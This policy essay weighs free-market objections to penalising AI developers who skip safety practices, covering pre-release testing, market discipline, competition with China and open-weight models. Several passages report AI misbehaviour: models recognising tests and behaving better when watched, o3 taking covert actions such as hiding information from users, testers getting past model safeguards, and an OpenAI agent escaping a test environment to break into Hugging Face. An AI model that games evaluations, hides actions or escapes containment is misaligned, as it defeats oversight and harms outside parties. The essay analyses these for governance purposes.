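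Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, used similar reasoning in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) to argue that new technologies in general should be legal by default. Governments should deal with problems as they appear, mainly through lawsuits, consumer protection law and public education. In his view, anyone who wants to restrict a technology in advance must make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. He objects that basing policy on the worst case prevents the best outcomes from ever happening. *Free to Build* (2026) finds a related idea in three American proposals of June 2026, which would regulate how people use AI and let developers decide how to build models.

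Critics of California's SB 1047 made the knowledge argument in 2024. Meta's Rob Sherman wrote to legislators that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Reason Foundation objected that one route to compliance required developers to meet a long list of official, academic and industry standards before training began, when there was no model to test. It also argued that developers of general-purpose tools could not foresee every misuse.

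Penalties can hold companies to an outdated practice. The National Institute of Standards and Technology published a third revision of its security guide in May 2024, but the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification rule, issued that October, still used the second. The Pentagon had a decent reason, since suppliers had spent years preparing for the second revision and wanted stable requirements. But a supplier that followed only the newer advice could have failed its assessment.

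### How reliable are tests before release?

Pre-release evaluation is a good test case for the argument because nearly every expert body recommends it and researchers have studied its weaknesses.

Some of the weaknesses come from ordinary bad measurement. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare results. Without such a test, a reader cannot tell whether one model is safer than another or only scored better by chance.

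More worryingly, models can recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Newer models are probably better at this.

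A model's ability to recognise a test matters because there is evidence that models then behave differently. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from its user. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, models misbehaved less when they thought they were being tested, so the researchers could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, concluded that the problem was becoming more common and that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

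Testing has also caused harm directly. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test environment. A regulator that penalised developers for declining such tests, without also asking how the tests were contained, could have made such accidents more frequent.

On the other side, tests have found both weaknesses and progress. The UK's AI Security Institute eventually got past the safeguards of every leading model it examined. But its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) also compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way around the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours for the second, a difference nobody could have known from the developers' published promises.

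Even an unreliable test gives officials some information, although passing it is nowhere near proof of safety. Suppose that 5 of every 100 new frontier models have a dangerous ability that their developers have missed. A test detects it in 70% of those models and raises a false alarm for 10% of the rest. A model that passes then has a 1.7% chance of having the ability, down from 5%. If models recognise the test and hide the ability half the time, detection falls to 35%, and a model that passes has a 3.7% chance. Failing is weaker evidence of danger than it may seem, because even with the better test nearly three in four failures would be false alarms.

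On these assumptions, a regulator has good reason to penalise a developer for refusing the test but little reason to penalise it for a single failure, which should instead prompt closer examination. The penalty should also apply to developers that refuse access to a qualified tester, since any named test becomes less useful as models come to recognise it.

Competent testing costs public money. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed federal framework partly because CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block one, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. The institute suggests that, with roughly five frontier laboratories to examine, government testing could be faster and more independent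 than building a new industry of private assessors.

The evidence therefore supports Hayek's warning against prescribing a method, but his argument is much weaker against a duty to share information. Buyers can learn from a rising price that tin is scarce, but the price of an AI model does not reveal what its developer's safety tests found. A regulator that received results from five developers might notice a pattern that none could see alone, and so make better use of scattered knowledge. Hayek was also less absolute than some of his followers. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he accepted rules requiring special precautions with poisonous substances, and he recognised that prices fail when a factory's smoke harms people who never deal with its owner.

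Thierer asks regulators to make a compelling case before they restrict a technology, but much of the evidence for that case would come from tests that the developer is free to refuse.

### Penalties that leave room for better methods

A legislature can take the knowledge argument seriously and still penalise careless developers. It has at least three ways to avoid locking in a weak safety practice, but each makes regulation less predictable for developers.

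| Approach | What developers can improve | What they cannot know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise bad outcomes | Any part of their methods | How much care will be enough |
| Accept equivalent alternatives | The method, if officials approve | Whether officials will approve |
| Let recommendations expire | Everything, once the date passes | Whether today's practice will still count |

The first approach fits free-market thinking best. A legislature might set a penalty for each time a developer's model breaks into an outside computer system, whatever precautions the developer had taken. The developer could then choose among tests, containment and slower training using knowledge that officials lack. Ball's 2025 draft statute partly takes this approach, because it would preserve states' general laws, including common law and consumer protection, while setting rules for developers at the national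 level.

Its main weakness is that an outcome has to happen first. That is acceptable for a small break-in but not for an epidemic, after which the developer probably couldn't pay anyway. Penalties for small incidents also encourage developers to hide them. American aviation has partly solved this problem. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for pilots and others, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that the pilot reported within ten days. An AI law could likewise waive the penalty for a developer that promptly reports an escape, but not for one that has repeated escapes.

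Allowing equivalent alternatives lets developers improve on a recommended practice before anything goes wrong. But a developer may spend months on a substitute that officials then reject. A regulator could reduce this risk by ruling on proposals within a fixed time and by promising not to penalise a developer for using an approved alternative unless the regulator has withdrawn its approval. That would protect the developer even if the alternative turned out to be worse than expected, and the public would bear the resulting harm.

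Expiry dates address the risk that a regulator will leave outdated recommendations in place through inertia. A recommendation to run a certain kind of evaluation could lapse after two years unless the regulator published evidence that the evaluation still worked. Developers might wait out an unpopular recommendation, and audit firms might hesitate to train staff for work that could disappear. But two years is already a long time for a frontier model, so a much longer period would defeat the purpose.

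According to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, the Great American AI Act draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws specifically about AI development. Legislators were thus willing to treat the division of power between Washington and the states as an experiment. They could do the same with a safety practice by giving it an expiry date.

For evaluations, the best approach would probably combine a lasting duty to give qualified testers access, a list of recommended tests that expires, and freedom to use alternatives to any of those tests. Developers would then know that the most important duty will last, and would face uncertainty only about details that ought to change.

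### Do customers and investors punish carelessness?

The second argument is that a careless developer will lose business even if the state does nothing. This assumes that customers will find out about the carelessness, will mind, and can switch to another developer. In September 2026, Vice President JD Vance relied on companies' own restraint, arguing that they could innovate without making harmful models. He said, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," according to White in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*.

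Market discipline works in some industries. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney, in *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989), found that investors marked down an airline's shares after a crash that was the airline's fault but not after other crashes. Passengers and insurers evidently care which airlines are careless, which gives airlines a strong financial reason to be careful.

But the victims of a plane crash are mostly the airline's customers. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo studied how companies' share prices moved when British financial regulators announced a penalty. On average, the companies lost nearly nine times as much in reputation as they paid in fines, but only when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors. When it had hurt third parties, share prices did not fall and may even have risen slightly.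 Similarly, Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found in 2005 that American polluters lost market value roughly equal to their legal penalties, with little sign that the market punished them further.

Most of the harm that safety recommendations aim to prevent would fall on outsiders. The July break-in is a small example, because Hugging Face was harmed as the owner of the system that OpenAI's agent entered, not as a user of the model. White quotes its chief executive, Clem Delangue, saying that whoever is responsible for cyberattacks should be "actually accountable for them". He did not propose leaving the matter to customers. Hugging Face then worked with OpenAI on security rather than boycotting it, and Delangue hoped that the episode would persuade laboratories to spend more on defenders.

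It is much harder to say whether the developers lost customers, revenue or value because of the incidents of 2026. Sales figures alone would not show this, because demand for AI has grown so fast that a developer could lose many customers over a break-in and still sell more than before. A fair test would compare contract renewals before and after the disclosures, and compare the developers involved with similar ones that had no incident.

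That comparison would be difficult, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents. Those disclosures also point to a weakness in the market argument, because a customer appalled by one laboratory's agents could not easily switch to a leading developer with a clean record. Customers also cannot punish a developer for incidents they do not know about, and California accuses OpenAI of keeping most of its incidents private.

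Politicians reacted quickly, and by 23 July House members had unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Some of the developers' later efforts, including the White House accord, may owe more to fear of legislation than to lost sales, although both could have played a part.

Business customers reacted sharply in 2026 when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, because they feared for their own government contracts. Customers can put pressure on a developer when their own interests are at stake, but in this case the developer was being punished for keeping a safeguard.

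Even perfectly informed customers would pay only for the protection they themselves receive. Suppose a containment system costs $30 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm, of which $10 million would fall on the developer's customers. Those customers would pay up to $10 million more for the safer product, so the developer would lose at least $20 million by installing the system, even though society would gain $70 million.

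Defenders of markets can reply that outsiders may sue, so developers have to care about harming them. This is a good reply for harms that a court can trace to a company and the company can pay for. The same two limits applied earlier to negligence law and insurance, so market discipline is weakest where the recommended practices matter most.

### The lead over foreign rivals

The third argument is that penalties slow domestic companies while foreign rivals face nothing similar, and that the world would be less safe or less free if those rivals took the lead. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, made this argument in September 2026, when he called the idea that China would copy American limits "extremely naive and extremely dangerous", White reports. His committee was nevertheless considering requirements for third-party testing.

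American free-market opinion is more divided than this suggests. At the same event, David Sacks dismissed predictions of human extinction as a "hoax" and pointed out that existing rules already hold AI companies responsible for harmful tools, but he did not rule out federal legislation that "actually makes sense". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, was negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill that could require government approval before some models launch.

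The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has emphasized differences among American laws more than China. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, accepts that a federal framework could help both consumers and industry, but only if it overrides state rules. He calls a patchwork of state laws "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues nearly the opposite, that unless Congress acts, states have an opening and even a moral duty to protect their citizens. A single federal penalty would not worsen the patchwork Londono objects to.

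How much a safety test would reduce a country's lead depends on when the test takes place. Suppose American developers are six months ahead. A 30-day test before public release would cut the lead that customers see to five months, but the developer could keep using the model internally to build the next one. If officials also had to test each model before internal use, the delays could accumulate. A developer that built three generations a year could lose up to 90 days a year, and the six-month lead could be gone in two years if rivals lost no time. This is a serious drawback of testing before internal use, which the SAFE AI Act draft includes. There is also a serious reason for such testing, because the break-ins of 2026 happened before release.

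Some recommended practices help protect the lead over foreign rivals. A foreign government that steals a model's weights catches up at once, whatever the developer's release schedule. Companies also scored worst on weight security when assessed on their 2023 promises. Someone whose main concern is China should want heavier penalties for declining to secure weights, even if they oppose penalties for almost everything else.

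Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat who wants to pause the most advanced AI development, calls the race "an arms race that we need to end". Ending it would require an agreement with China, which a domestic penalty cannot secure.

### What China requires of its own developers

Chinese developers also face rules. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. By the end of March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 346 generative AI services.

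Under a technical document from February 2024, developers had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions for the assessment, covering 31 risks. In a sample of the answers, at least 90% had to be acceptable. Developers also needed a separate set of questions that the model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of them. An American developer that resented a voluntary 30-day window would resent these requirements much more.

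These rules weaken the claim that China leaves its developers unregulated, but they do not make the two countries' safety burdens equal. Many of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination and commercial misconduct. A model could refuse every forbidden political question and still be highly capable of hacking hospital computer systems. The 2023 measures also exempt research and services that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, so they would do little to stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally.

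An American legislator can reasonably conclude from China's experience that a short approval process does not by itself prevent a country from competing in AI. But that experience does not show that a demanding test for catastrophic risks would do as little harm to a country's ability to compete.

### Delayed releases and relocation

Europe provides the best evidence that rules delay products. Google made its Bard chatbot available in 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but left out the EU, where it launched Bard two months later, after questions from Ireland's privacy regulator. Meta paused the European launch of its AI assistant in June 2024 and introduced the assistant there in March 2025. It also excluded companies and individuals based in the EU from its licence for some Llama models that handle images.

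European users therefore waited between two and nine months for these chatbots. However, the main obstacle was privacy law, and a regulator asking for an audit would raise different questions from one objecting to training on people's posts. The delays also affected releases in one market rather than the companies' research, so a rival in China gained little when Meta released a product later in France than in Texas.

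Two American developers restricted or withdrew new models in 2026, although no statute on AI safety required it. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request, and Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the export control directive. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* cites the second case as a warning that governments and developers face uncertainty without a clear law. This complicates the argument about foreign rivals, because a known rule with a fixed deadline might reduce the United States' lead less than improvised pressure does.

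Threats to relocate are common and easy to make. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in May 2023 that the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, and two days later said it had no plans to leave. In 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The bill failed, so nobody could see whether they would have left.

Developers would often gain little by relocating. The EU's rules for general-purpose models apply to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever its offices are, so a developer can escape them only by giving up European customers. But a company can avoid a rule on where it may train or test a model by moving that work, and still keep its customers.

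Commercial drones are an example of this. In March 2015 the FAA gave Amazon permission to test an experimental delivery drone outdoors in the United States. Five days later, Amazon's Paul Misener told a Senate subcommittee that the approved design was already obsolete and that Amazon was testing newer ones abroad. Slow approval had moved research out of the country and left the American permit covering an outdated design, much as Hayek's followers would predict. A frontier training run would be harder to move than drone tests, since it needs enormous computing centres and scarce staff, but a regulator that took eight months to approve a test plan would give developers a good reason to try.

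### Would the SAFE AI Act end open-weight releases?

Penalties are hardest to apply to open-weight models, because developers cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Foreign competition is also strongest in open-weight models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open weights and proposes a safe harbour for American developers that publish their weights.

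Open models had already divided the industry in July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering limits on them. Nvidia organised an open letter against the limits. According to Techdirt, OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but joined within days, and Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic denied wanting a ban, but Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, thought the restrictions Anthropic favoured would remove everything that made open models good.

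The SAFE AI Act draft has revived the dispute. Its sponsors released the text by 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. They did not mention open weights when they announced their outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), so the dispute is about how the draft's general powers would affect a model that its developer no longer controls.

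On the restrictive reading, the draft would end American open-weight releases of frontier models without explicitly banning them. An emergency order cannot halt copies on thousands of private computers, so a cautious Commerce Secretary might never let a developer publish the weights. CAISI could also require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" (quoted by Hashim and colleagues), which no developer can do once strangers have downloaded the model. Liability would be the greatest deterrent, because if developers must pay for their models' unintended actions against third parties, a company might owe damages for a copy that someone else had altered to remove its safeguards.

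Under the permissive reading, which is based on the purpose of the tests, a developer could let government evaluators examine an open model before release, meet the federal standards and publish the weights. The oversight clause would apply to the developer's own research. Hashim and colleagues read it roughly this way, as a power to stop fully automated AI research and development. The emergency power would be for serious and immediate danger, so it would not affect an ordinary release. If a stranger retrained a model to attack hospitals, its attacks would arguably be that person's intended actions rather than the developer's unintended ones.

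The permissive reading is more convincing on oversight and emergency orders, but the restrictive reading is stronger on liability, because a company's lawyers would base their advice on the worst plausible interpretation. A model that escapes a careless user's control falls between the two readings. A sentence stating when the original developer stops being responsible for an altered copy would settle much of the dispute.

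The same argument arose over SB 1047. Reason Foundation criticised an early version for requiring a developer to be able to shut down a model and all its copies and derivatives, which is impossible once people have downloaded it. The legislature later limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. It also made a company that spent at least $10 million retraining someone else's model responsible for the result. A federal bill could adopt both rules.

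Excusing the developer from duties it cannot perform would make testing before publication more important, because the developer could not fix problems afterward. The tests would have to include attempts to retrain the model and strip out its safeguards, as its future users will. They should also compare the model with models people can already download. If a Chinese model with the same dangerous abilities is freely available, blocking an American one prevents little additional harm. But if the American model would be the first with those abilities, foreign competition is no reason to publish it, because foreign rivals could download it too.
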